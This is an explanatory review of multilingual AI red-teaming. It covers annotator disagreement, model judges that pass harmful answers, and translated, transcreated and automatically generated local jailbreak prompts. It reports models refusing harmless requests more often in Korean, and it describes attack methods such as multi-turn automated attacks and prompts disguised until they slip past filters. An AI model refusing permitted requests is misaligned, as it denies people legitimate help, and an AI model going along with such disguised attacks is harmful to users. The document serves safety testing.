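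STAR's annotators agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Some of the disagreement came from unclear rules rather than from different backgrounds. For example, annotators differed over whether a fictional story containing stereotypes promotes them, which a clearer rule could settle without changing who judges.

### How much disagreement follows group lines

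Most rating tasks use three to five people per conversation, which is too few to show how a population would judge it. If 40% of people would call an answer harmful, a random panel of three will call it harmful by majority vote 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is on the panel.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used far larger panels to rate conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They had 123 Americans, recruited to balance age and ethnicity, each rate the same 350 conversations. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 57 women and 47 men. For a second set of 990 conversations, they recruited 173 raters in the United States and India and collected 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

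On the 350 conversations, Latino raters agreed with one another most by a measure that corrects for chance. White raters were the most likely to choose their own group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters the least likely. The two measures can rank groups differently. If nearly everyone in a group calls nearly everything safe, most of them will pick the popular answer, but their chance-corrected score can still be low because much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Both measures describe agreement within a group, so neither shows which group saw more harm.

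*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023) also reports significant differences between raters from different regions in how they judged chatbot conversations. It found significant differences between annotation platforms too. If one company recruits the American raters and another the Indian raters, the companies' training and pay may account for part of the gap between the two countries.

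In a newer study, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people recruited online to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. Ratings were somewhat lower among men, more educated people and more liberal people, and higher among people who had experienced online abuse. But all the demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27.3%. The requests ranged from harmless to extreme, which limits how much differences between people could explain. Still, an annotator's demographic group is a weak guide to how they will rate a particular request.

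*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites research in which people's moral values and individual rating habits predicted their safety labels better than demographics did. These traits are costly to measure, so demographics remain a useful substitute.

Matching also can't settle questions that divide a community. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines reclaimed language, such as slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and finds that attitudes toward it vary within communities.

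Some disagreement is only about how harmful something must be to count as harmful. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, four annotators ranked the categories of harmful prompts in almost the same order, although their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. When they had to label the models' answers as either harmful or safe, they disagreed on 27% of them. Their average Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.31. Requiring a yes-or-no answer can therefore overstate how much people disagree.

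### Separating danger from offence

Two annotators may also disagree because they are answering different questions. Suppose a user in Taiwan sends a chatbot a photo of a clock and asks whether to give it as a present. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. If the chatbot says yes, one annotator may call the answer safe because a clock is not dangerous, and another may call it bad because the gift would upset the recipient.

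In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) assess safety and cultural fit separately. Their test set has 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, each pairing a short text with an image. Local teams chose the hazards instead of adapting a Western list. For a subset of the prompts, three bilingual annotators with experience of the place rated each answer. They counted an answer as unsafe if it encouraged material harm, physical danger or something illegal there, such as taking an e-cigarette into Singapore, and as culturally inappropriate if it broke social or religious norms. They also rated the severity of each kind of failure from 1 to 5.

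Ratings of safety and cultural appropriateness can differ widely. On English prompts from Pakistan, an automated judge found no safety violations in one model's answers but rated 41% of them culturally inappropriate. That percentage is rough, since it appears to represent 7 answers out of 17.

Agreement between the human annotators varied a great deal:

| Prompts | Krippendorff's alpha | Annotators |
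|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | above 0.91 | 3 volunteers |
| Singapore | above 0.91 | 15 people, in Malay and Tamil groups |
| India, Pakistan, Taiwan | 0.35 to 0.65 | 4 per language in India, 3 volunteers in Pakistan, volunteers in Taiwan |
| South Korea, in English | above 0.9 | 9 people recruited by a company |
| South Korea, in Korean | about 0.5 | 9 of the paper's co-authors |

Agreement among annotators doesn't establish that their ratings are reliable, because three volunteers who trained for the same task may share the same blind spots. The drop in South Korea could come from the language or from the fact that different people rated the two sets. In India, every Hindi and Tamil annotator was Hindu, so nobody in those groups could say how a Muslim or a Christian would take a remark about their religion. Singapore's groups included no ethnic Chinese annotators, although most Singaporeans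 are ethnic Chinese. A Malay Singaporean may well know about the clock, but the ratings don't measure how offended a Chinese Singaporean would be. Three local annotators are clearly better than three distant ones, but they can still all come from one part of local society.

### When the judge is a model

Most research on red-teaming doesn't rely on human annotators to judge outputs. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that only 13 used human annotators. Thirty-nine used classifiers, which are models trained to label text, and 35 asked a general language model to judge. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, so in many studies a program judges outputs by a definition that the researchers took from someone else.

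Wan and colleagues then had eight automated judges label the same 1,040 English answers from two Llama models. One of the researchers labelled the answers too and counted 48 successful attacks. All eight judges agreed on 928 answers, nearly all of which were failed attacks. They split on the other 112, which included most of the successful attacks (39 of 48).

Percentage agreement hides this problem. A judge that called every answer safe would agree with the human on 95% of them, but its kappa would be zero. The eight judges' kappas ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. OpenAI's moderation filter had the lowest, and it often flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. It made Llama 3 look more vulnerable than the other model, while another classifier made Llama 3 look less vulnerable. The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

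The human labels also have limits because they came from one person, whose background matters even when the question is factual. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

The study used only English. The best evidence for other languages comes from the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, in which government safety institutes and similar bodies tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. A third model judged the answers, and human annotators then checked its labels. By the human labels, answers in most languages were slightly less safe than answers in English, and the models were weakest against jailbreaks.

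The model judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, the rate was 5% or lower. These figures appear to combine disagreements over whether an answer was acceptable with disagreements over whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge and the humans agreed on acceptability 97% of the time and differed mostly over what counted as a refusal.

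For Japanese, the exercise published the full counts for one set of 400 prompts, which show how the judge did on harm alone:

| Japanese answers | Humans found unacceptable | Judge also found unacceptable | Judge missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 of 400 | 41 | 40 (49%) |
| Second model | 30 of 400 | 11 | 19 (63%) |

The judge and the humans disagreed about acceptability on only 59 of the 800 answers (7%), but all 59 were failures that the judge missed, and they made up more than half of the failures in the data. A developer relying on this judge would have put the first model's failure rate at 10% instead of 20%. The real gap could be larger, because the Japanese annotators could see the judge's labels while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

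Pluralis has a similar problem, although its judge is more elaborate. Parrish and colleagues combined several models and tuned their instructions against human ratings, but the combination still missed 61% to 68% of the violations that humans had found in models that rarely fail. The judges also disagreed with each other. For one model's answers in Indian Tamil, the grade for cultural fit ranged from "Excellent" to "Poor" depending on the judge.

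In the joint test, the judge's most common recurring error was to accept answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In French, a model declined to reveal a password but named it while explaining what the password was not, and the judge recorded this as a success for the safeguard. In Farsi, the judge often missed refusals that did not come at the start of an answer. Farsi refusals tend to begin with an explanation because a blunt "no" can seem rude. The judge also accepted an English story about a man named Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi version whose hero had an Afghan name. In Kiswahili, it marked some harmless answers as unsafe.

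Because a model judge's errors differ by language, it can make one language look safer than another even when the answers are equally safe. Human judges can have the same effect, and the 2024 Singapore exercise risked this by using different people for English and regional prompts. In the joint test, the French and English annotators read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought them detailed enough to be useful. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's copyright has expired, so a prompt meant to test copying his poetry could not reveal a copyright violation. The organisers attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so up to a fifth may come from the judges.

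If a judge's mistakes are mostly harmful answers that it passed as safe, people who review only the answers it flags will never find them. Human annotators need to read a sample of the answers it passed.

### Three votes to two

When several people rate an answer, someone has to turn their ratings into a decision. Suppose a school's chatbot tells a parent that children from the river villages usually do best in practical subjects. Two of the five annotators call the answer harmful. They grew up in those villages, where teachers have long used this idea to keep children out of academic classes. The other three are from the city and consider the answer friendly advice.

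The answer is safe by majority vote but harmful if any objection is enough. Under arbitration, a sixth person reads everyone's reasons and decides, so the result depends on who that person is.

Suppose the panel judges many answers, since a single one can't show which rule works best. Each villager recognises this kind of stereotype 80% of the time, and each city annotator 10% of the time. Everyone also mistakenly objects to 10% of harmless answers. An arbitrator decides whenever the five disagree, and is as accurate as other people from the same place.

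| Rule | Village stereotypes caught | Harmless answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18% | 1% |
| Any objection counts | 97% | 41% |
| Arbitrator from the villages | 78% | 4% |
| Arbitrator from the city | 10% | 4% |

Majority vote fails here because the villagers can get an answer flagged only if a city annotator votes with them. The developer recruited two people who could see the harm, then adopted a rule under which their objections usually have no effect. Letting a single objection flag an answer solves this, but it flags so many harmless answers that developers would probably stop taking the flags seriously, or train the chatbot to avoid mentioning the villages at all.

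Arbitration works well if the arbitrator can recognise the harm. A city arbitrator might do better than the figure given if the villagers' explanations persuade them. In STAR, arbitrators usually weighed the arguments and agreed partly with each annotator. Arbitration also takes a lot of work, since 41% of even the harmless answers in this example would need it. STAR reduced this work by calling an arbitrator only when two ratings were far apart.

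A cheaper rule would flag an answer whenever both villagers object. It would catch 64% of the stereotypes and wrongly flag only 1% of the harmless answers. But it works only if the developer already knows which group an answer might harm. STAR's instructions named that group, but the instructions for an open-ended exercise often wouldn't.

### Different values or unstable opinions

The right rule depends partly on what a disagreement means. Li and colleagues treat it as information about people's values and object to averaging it away. They found the most disagreement over moderately to highly harmful requests, such as a question about which objects people most often use to injure themselves. A researcher and someone whose child has self-harmed could reasonably disagree about how harmful that question is.

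In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argued that many of these same ratings may not express a settled opinion. They compared the ratings one person gave to similar requests. For three pairs with the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of it. In another dataset, someone rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

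Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no view, or form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If so, a system that represents everyone's preferences may be representing accidents of wording. When they removed the less consistent annotators from the PluriHarms data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the requests. Consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average.

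That last result may simply reflect strict rating. Someone who rates nearly everything at 95 will look consistent because their ratings have little room to move. Removing inconsistent people could then leave a panel of strict raters rather than thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better models. Three pairs of requests are also a small sample for measuring how much wording matters.

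In their data, demographic traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, which weakens the argument that groups differ because some are careless. Random inconsistency spread evenly across groups should blur a difference between them rather than create one, so a gap that appears in a large sample is unlikely to come from unstable opinions alone.

On a small panel, disagreement may not reflect a real difference between groups. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that, with three annotators, a two-to-one split could mean that one of them misread the text. The school chatbot's panel is only slightly better. If two of its five members objected at random, they would be the two villagers one time in ten, so hundreds of answers would produce many splits along group lines by chance.

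Asking again would help to separate the two explanations. The developer could show the panel the same answer a week later, or a reworded version, and add more people from both places. If the villagers keep objecting and the city annotators don't, the disagreement reflects what they know or value. If the objectors keep changing, it is probably noise. Collecting written explanations would also help, because people who consistently interpret "harmful" in different ways will give stable answers too.

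### Choosing judges by type of harm

Disagreement between raters is useful information when the harm depends on how people receive the words, as with slurs, stereotypes and insults to a religion. When a question has a checkable answer, such as whether a chatbot leaked a password or recommended a fatal dose, disagreement means that some raters are wrong. If four raters think a dose is safe and a fifth, a pharmacist, thinks it would kill, the developer should find out whether the pharmacist is right instead of reporting that 80% judged it safe.

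| Type of output | Likely meaning of a split | Sensible way to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes or abuse about a group | Different knowledge or values | Several members of the group, plus outsiders, with a matched arbitrator |
| Breach of custom or religious norms | Different values, including within the community | Local people from several communities, with cultural fit rated separately and the split published |
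| Leaked data, dangerous instructions, wrong medical facts | Somebody is mistaken | Experts, who check any credible objection |
| Help with something illegal | Different laws, or ignorance of the law | Someone who knows the law where the user lives |
| Trivial or vaguely defined cases | Unstable opinions or an unclear rule | Clearer instructions and repeated ratings |

Many outputs belong in more than one row. Whether instructions for making a weapon would work is a factual question, but how much detail is too much depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, and experts can disagree about that. For severe harms such as these, it makes sense to review an output more closely after even one credible objection, because missing a failure is far worse than wasting an hour of an expert's time.

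Developers should also keep each annotator's rating and reasons, and any background the annotator agrees to share. Anyone can then apply a different rule to the same ratings. If the developer stores only the final label, the school chatbot's answer is marked safe, with no record that both villagers objected.

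## Deciding what translation and automation can replace

Recruiting local testers and judges is slow and expensive, so developers look for substitutes. They can translate English tests, change the scenarios' setting to another country, have a model write new tests from local documents, or have it write variations of a few prompts that local people wrote. Each method starts with more local knowledge than the one before, and that knowledge largely determines which harms it can find.

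Suppose an English test prompt asks a chatbot for help with a rental scam in Chicago. Translation produces a Korean request about the same scam in Chicago. Transcreation, which changes the names, places and institutions as well as the language, moves the scam to Seoul. A model given Korean court rulings might instead write a test about the kinds of fraud specific to *jeonse*, a system in which tenants hand over a very large deposit. A tenant who lost her deposit this way may also remember how the swindler won her trust, which the ruling might not record.

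### Translating English tests

Translation works best for harms that hardly depend on place, such as instructions for making a weapon. It can also be used for whole conversations. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) describes Amazon's MM-ART system. People wrote 117 opening prompts, and small models used five of these at a time as examples for writing hundreds more. Another model then continued each conversation for five turns. It wrote only in English, and a translation service translated its messages into the target language and the answers back into English for the next turn.

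The researchers counted an attack as successful if any of the five answers in a conversation was unsafe. Across six models, the success rate was 41% in English, 45% in Spanish, 53% in German, 66% in Hindi and 71% in Japanese. In English, the models were on average 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one, so a program that continues the conversation can find many failures that single questions miss.

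The differences between languages are less certain. The Llama models did not officially support Japanese, and the judge read the answers in English translation. Dan and colleagues cite evidence that translation systems can add or hide toxic content. Singhania and colleagues rely on a previous finding that machine translation hardly changes how well attacks work, but the isiZulu experiment described earlier found a large difference.

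MM-ART can look for unsafe answers in many languages, but every request starts in English, so it has the same gaps as any other translated test.

### Moving the scenario as well as the language

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that people had transcreated by hand. Native Korean speakers translated English prompts about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information into Korean, replaced American institutions and places with comparable Korean ones, and translated the result back to check that the intent had survived. The researchers barred them from using AI tools.

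The design separates the effect of language from the effect of setting. Each of the 670 tasks tied to a particular country came in four versions, combining two languages (English and Korean) with two settings. Another 565 tasks mentioned no country and varied only by language.

For each task, experts wrote up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details in the answer. Each question had a weight from 1 to 3. The score was the percentage of the total weight that the answer earned, and a refusal scored zero. For example, if a task had three questions weighted 1, 2 and 3, an answer that gave only the details for the first two would score 50%.

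Across 14 models, switching the attacks to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching them to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. Most studies of translated attacks have found the opposite. One likely reason is that red-teamers had polished the original attacks in English against American models, and the tricks may have become less effective after the switch.

Lee and colleagues checked this by reducing each attack to a plain request of one or two sentences, and the average difference between the languages nearly disappeared. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 percentage points, but the five open ones complied more often, by 6 points. Because this test counted compliance instead of harmful details, its numbers aren't directly comparable with the harm scores. The results still suggest that a translated jailbreak can make an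 open model look safer in Korean than it would be against an attacker who polished the jailbreak in Korean.

Some of the apparent safety was also plain reluctance. Models refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often.

Transcreation swaps one detail in a prompt for a comparable one while keeping the original intent. Translators can use it to turn an American weapons site into a Korean one, but even good translators can't use it to cover a harm that has no American counterpart, because there is no original prompt to adapt.

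### Writing tests from local documents

*CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Datumo, a company in Seoul, that keeps only the outline of an English request. A request for an article calling Black New Yorkers lazy becomes a request for an article that attributes some bad quality to some group in some place. A program collects laws, court decisions, news and forum posts from the target country, people or programs filter out irrelevant material, and a model uses the rest to fill in the outline. In one Thai example, the group became people from Isan, a region of Thailand.

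The researchers compared this method with three cheaper ones, using 1,200 Korean prompts for each. The first was direct translation. In the second, GPT-4.1 adapted the prompts from its own knowledge. In the third, local names chosen by people were put into fixed templates. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers.

| Success rate of plain requests in Korean | Translated | Adapted from the model's own knowledge | Templates with hand-picked local names | Local documents |
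|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 32.4% | 31.9% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.6% | 18.5% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6% | 9.8% | 9.3% | 20.1% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 11.9% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 23.1% |

On average, adapting the prompts from the model's own knowledge raised the success rate by 2 points over translation, while using local documents raised it by 11. The templates barely helped, even though people had picked the names by hand. This is fair evidence against rigid templates, but we can learn little from it about how well the same people would have done by writing whole prompts.

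Kim and colleagues also tested Khmer, for which far less text is available. On one Gemma model, the average success rate across 12 types of harm was about 10% with translated prompts and 23% with prompts based on local documents.

They attribute the Korean gains mainly to gaps in models' cultural knowledge. Llama gave harmful answers to 9% of detailed English prompts set in the West and 44% of detailed Korean prompts set in Korea. For EXAONE, a Korean model, the rates were 22% and 23%. But the comparison changes the language and the setting together, so it can't show how much of Llama's gap comes from culture. ROK-FORTRESS includes the missing combinations, English prompts set in Korea and Korean prompts set in the West. The open models it tested also complied more with plain requests in Korean than in English, so the two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest.

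*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, described earlier, compared translated and culturally adapted prompts in the same language. The adapted prompts succeeded 9.3 points more often on average, with gains ranging from 2.6 to 18.6 points depending on the model and language. But after adaptation, Korean prompts about false information succeeded 15.5 points less often, and Khmer prompts about illegal activities 9.2 points less often. A developer who replaced a translated test with an adapted one would therefore miss some failures, and should run both. Local experts still gathered the source material and reviewed the finished prompts.

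Disinformation is a good subject for this approach because fact-checkers already record it. For *Anecdoctoring* (2025), Cuevas, Dash and colleagues collected 9,815 fact-checks from India and the United States, in English, Hindi and Spanish. A program grouped similar claims into 501 recurring stories. A model then mapped the people, places and events in each story and used the map to write instructions for a misleading tweet. A researcher on the team who knew the language and country reviewed each attack.

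| Average success rate over four languages and places | One random claim | All claims in a story | Map of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 70% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 27% | 31% |

GPT-4o also wrote the attacks, so its own rate may be too high. The fact-checks changed the content most. None of the five people named most often in the Indian stories were among the top five in the American ones, but the lists for two languages in the same country were similar. So an American disinformation test translated into Hindi would be about the wrong people, but one written for Indian English might need little more than translation to work in Hindi.

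The method still relies on the work of local fact-checkers, who had already found and investigated the claims. Cuevas and colleagues did not pay them because the data were public, but they suggest that larger projects should fund such organisations. They estimate that fact-checks exist for more than 70 countries. The method would miss rumours that spread only in private messages or that no one has checked yet.

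### Letting a model search and local people choose

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a model look for the harms itself. The test covers ten countries, each in one language. It contains 4,500 attacks built around local crimes, prejudices and conflicts, and 1,000 harmless-looking requests that hide a cultural mistake, such as a plan that involves throwing away bread in Türkiye, where people consider this disrespectful.

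For each country, a model with web search proposed harms and taboos, and another model discarded weak suggestions. Two native speakers chose the best of the remaining suggestions, then the best of the requests based on them. These speakers had lived in the country for at least 15 years and had at least a bachelor's degree. For the jailbreak part, a program disguised each harmful request until it got past three trial models.

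| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Hidden mistakes noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Gemini detected the most cultural mistakes, yet over 40% of the attacks on it succeeded, so a developer can't infer one ability from the other. The two may still be related. Across all ten large models tested, those that resisted attacks better also tended to detect more mistakes (the correlation between attack success and awareness was −0.74), but three open models account for much of this. Among the seven closed models the correlation was −0.27, and seven models are too few to distinguish no relationship from a fairly strong one.

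The native speakers could reject the model's suggestions, which protected the test from customs the model had invented. But they could only choose from the model's list, so a taboo it never suggested could not be included, even if both speakers knew it well.

### Expanding prompts that people wrote

The most local of the cheaper methods has people write prompts, then uses a model to generate more from them. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, describes the Aya red-teaming dataset, for which paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts. The writers labelled each harm as global, meaning people everywhere would recognise it, or local, meaning it depends on cultural or historical context. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao, an indigenous group, shouldn't get an education counted as local.

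| Language | Prompts | Labelled local |
|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 1,009 | 49% |
| French | 813 | 45% |
| English | 987 | 42% |
| Spanish | 782 | 35% |
| Hindi | 915 | 34% |
| Russian | 1,007 | 26% |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 24% |
| Arabic | 900 | 19% |
| All | 7,419 | 34% |

The share of local prompts doesn't show that translation misses a third of all harms, because it depends on what the writers, working from a list of categories, chose to write and what they counted as local. Arabic speakers had a lower share than French speakers, but they surely don't face fewer local harms. The English share is more useful. Over 40% of the English prompts were local too, so a developer who translates an English test may be asking a model in Serbian or Filipino about problems local to somewhere else.

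To get enough training data, Aakanksha and colleagues took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had a model rephrase them and write alternatives. This produced 5,457 examples, or about nine per original prompt if the originals came from the six training languages. Training a small model on the local examples alone reduced its harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, more than training on the global examples did. A few dozen well-chosen local prompts per language can evidently be useful well beyond their own culture, at least for that one model.

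Expansion is good at finding new wordings for harms already identified, but it does much less to widen the range of harms covered. If the 50 local prompts in a language contain 30 distinct harms, 5,000 variations on them may still contain only those 30.

### Could models replace the team?

Some companies already present automation as a replacement for local specialists. Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute* reports that a method from the telecoms company KT and Korea University lets developers build local safety tests "even without cultural experts", and at lower cost. This would work generally only if models could identify the local harms, write good tests for them, and judge the answers correctly.

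Models can supply a good deal of knowledge about what is harmful in a particular culture. In XL-SafetyBench, the ten large models recognised a cultural mistake 83% of the time when it was the subject of a short question, but only 50% of the time when the same mistake was one detail in a longer task. A developer will therefore learn more by asking a model directly for a country's taboos than by relying on it to notice them while testing something else.

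The 83% is probably too high, because a model with web search had proposed every taboo in the test, and other models may be more likely to know the taboos that a model would propose. Models built for a particular country didn't do better. Choi and colleagues tested 27 of them, and most detected fewer than 15% of the hidden mistakes.

CAGE gives a less favourable picture, since GPT-4.1's built-in knowledge produced only a small part of the gain that local documents did. Newer models have more built-in knowledge, and web search gives them access to many of the same documents, so the gap will probably narrow for anything that people have written about online. Neither will help with knowledge that nobody has published, which may include the prejudice behind the school chatbot's remark on the river villages.

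**Writing the tests.** Singhania and colleagues found that strictly trained models such as Llama and Claude refused to write attacks, so they used Mistral's models. These refusals are inconvenient but don't prevent automation, since other researchers got Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to write harmful prompts. The quality of the generated attacks is a bigger problem, especially in languages with little text.

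The largest check is in *SEA-Guard*, for which Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) generated examples to train safety filters in eight languages used in Southeast Asia. They gave a model a country, a topic, detailed guidelines and an invented persona, then used models to label and filter the results, which left 870,000 examples per language. Thirty-two native speakers checked 100 examples each. Overall, they rated 80% as high quality, 12% as correctly labelled but less well written, and 8% as poor.

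The model did much worse in Burmese than the average suggests, sometimes slipping into Thai or English. About 264 of the 3,200 checked examples were poor, and most of those were Burmese. If each language had four checkers, at least a third of the checked Burmese examples were poor. Generated text is also repetitive. Harmless prompts were often questions and harmful ones commands, and the researchers removed about 130,000 examples per language that a program could classify just from which words they contained.

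Even so, a filter trained on the data scored 79.5 on a Southeast Asian safety test, while ShieldGemma, the strongest existing filter on that task, scored 75.1. The same group built the test, but native speakers wrote part of it, so a filter can evidently learn something about real local harms from artificial examples.

Models can also write far more prompts than a human team can. But extra attempts don't help when the chance of finding a harm is zero, as with the earlier team that had no Khmer speakers.

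In XL-SafetyBench, GPT-5.2's judgments matched those of human annotators on 83% of jailbreak answers and 88% of cultural ones. This makes it useful for a first sorting, but high agreement can hide many missed failures, as the previous section showed.

Judges that work well on one version of a test may do worse on another. Lee and colleagues tried every panel of three from 24 judge set-ups and scored each panel on a scale where 1 means no missed harms and no false alarms. The panel that did best on the original English version scored 0.88 there but only 0.75 on the fully Korean version. The most accurate single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gave a verdict on only 77% of the items and refused the rest.

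Models seem better at recognising clear local harms than disputed ones. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues asked native speakers in seven countries to write safe and unsafe prompts about 1,338 local topics. They also built a set of requests about things people should not do in each country, and a general set translated from English. They then measured how well 20 models and filters separated harmful from harmless text.

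On average, the models scored 5 to 6 points lower on prompts in the local languages than on the English versions. But GPT-4o scored 98 out of 100 on the prompts native speakers wrote in local languages and 92 on the translated general prompts. It scored only 60 on the requests about things not to do.

Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which gives lower marks when harmful items are rarer. The annotators also disagreed more about cultural material than about general topics. For example, some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not. Training a model on more information about Thailand can't settle such a case, because well-informed Thais disagree about it.

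### A division of labour

None of these studies supports leaving local people out altogether, but several show that a few local people can direct a large amount of automated work. The sources rarely give costs. Singhania and colleagues, for example, call human testing in every language prohibitively expensive but give no figure. The estimates below are therefore rough. They combine prices and workloads from different studies and exclude the costs of computing and the developer's own staff.

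| Work | Sensible way to do it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating tests for widely recognised harms in many languages | Machine translation, with a speaker checking a sample | $20 to translate 5,000 short prompts into one language |
| Putting known types of harm into a local setting | A model with local documents, and at least two local reviewers | $900 per country for reviewing |
| Finding harms that nobody has listed | Local people writing their own prompts | $26,000 to $32,000 for 5,000 prompts from one place |
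| Rewording, repeating and extending successful attacks | A model, with speakers checking that the text is natural | Mostly computing |
| Judging answers | A model for clear cases, people for disputed cases and a sample of the rest | $4 per conversation that people judge |

The translation figure uses Google's 2023 price and assumes 200 characters per prompt. The reviewing figure is based on XL-SafetyBench, where each native speaker would have reviewed up to about 450 suggestions per country. It assumes three minutes per suggestion and $20 an hour, which is probably too little for specialists. The cost of original prompts comes from a full university contract in the PLACES study. The cost of judging is based on the hours STAR's annotators worked, also at $20 an hour.

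By these estimates, original local prompts cost over a thousand times as much as translated ones, so it makes little sense to pay people to write prompts that a program could translate. With $50,000, a developer could translate its existing tests into 50 languages for $1,000, pay reviewers in ten countries $9,000, fund one local team for about $30,000, and have people judge 2,500 conversations with the rest. The local team should probably come from a place about which little is online, because a model with web search would find the least information there. Its members should also write their own prompts before they see the model's suggestions, or they may spend their time improving a list that leaves out what they know.

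## Measuring what wider recruitment added

Marginal coverage measures what wider recruitment added by counting the distinct failures that a new group finds and the old group does not, at equal effort. Suppose a developer hires a local team for $30,000 and the team reports 90 failures. The developer can't tell from that total alone whether the team was worth the money, because the usual testers may already have found all 90, or might have found them in another few weeks.

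Almost any second team finds something new, even if its members are just like those of the first. The fair comparison is therefore between adding a different kind of tester and adding more of the same kind.

For people, effort usually means hours, which are hard to measure when testers work from home. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on a defence against jailbreaks, estimated hours by dividing time into equal slots and counting a tester as active in any slot with at least one query. It used the slot length that best matched the hours testers reported in a survey, although people may overstate their hours. Programs need a different unit because, as Feffer and colleagues point out, prompts and computing power limit them more than time does. A comparison between people and programs probably has to use cost.

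### When two prompts show the same failure

Counting successful prompts overstates what a team found, because many attacks can rely on the same few ideas. In the red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses, 696 dialogues (51%) relied mainly on impersonation or fictional scenarios.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) corrects for this by listing the components of each jailbreak and ignoring any that all the jailbreaks share. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. If all the jailbreaks have equal weight, the effective number of different ones is n² divided by the sum of the overlaps. The sum counts each pair twice and includes each jailbreak's overlap with itself, which is 1. Ten jailbreaks count as ten if they have nothing in common, as 1.8 if every pair overlaps by half, and as one if they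 are identical.

This method measures the variety of attack routes, which can differ from the variety of failures. Ten routes to the same leaked password might all succeed because of one badly designed filter.

Some researchers instead use an embedding map, in which a program places prompts with similar meanings close together. A team whose prompts spread widely across the map has written about many subjects, but may not have found many failures. For example, a model could give the same insult about people from one province in response to questions about a festival and a factory, which would be far apart on the map. Two requests that differ only in a surname would be very close together, but the model could respond to one with a caste insult and invent a criminal record in response to the other.

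*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) gives some evidence that unrelated-looking text can have similar effects inside models. Some of its attacks added strings of characters that made no sense to people and differed from one request to the next, yet these attacks formed a cluster in the models' internal activity. According to the paper, jailbreaks with similar meanings also don't necessarily work through the same process.

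A better rule is to count two prompts as one failure if they lead to the same kind of harm and the same fix would stop both. Developers often don't know the fix in advance, so someone can instead record what harm each failure causes, whom it affects, and any language or setting it depends on. Two people who don't know which team found each failure can then group the records.

The estimates described below also depend on how finely items are grouped. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied one of them to items that a program had grouped by shared words. With a coarse grouping, the estimated total was about 191 kinds for one benchmark and 550 for another. A finer grouping would count some rewordings as new kinds and raise the totals. A developer should choose a coarse and a fine grouping rule before testing, then check whether the new team's contribution looks worthwhile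 under both.

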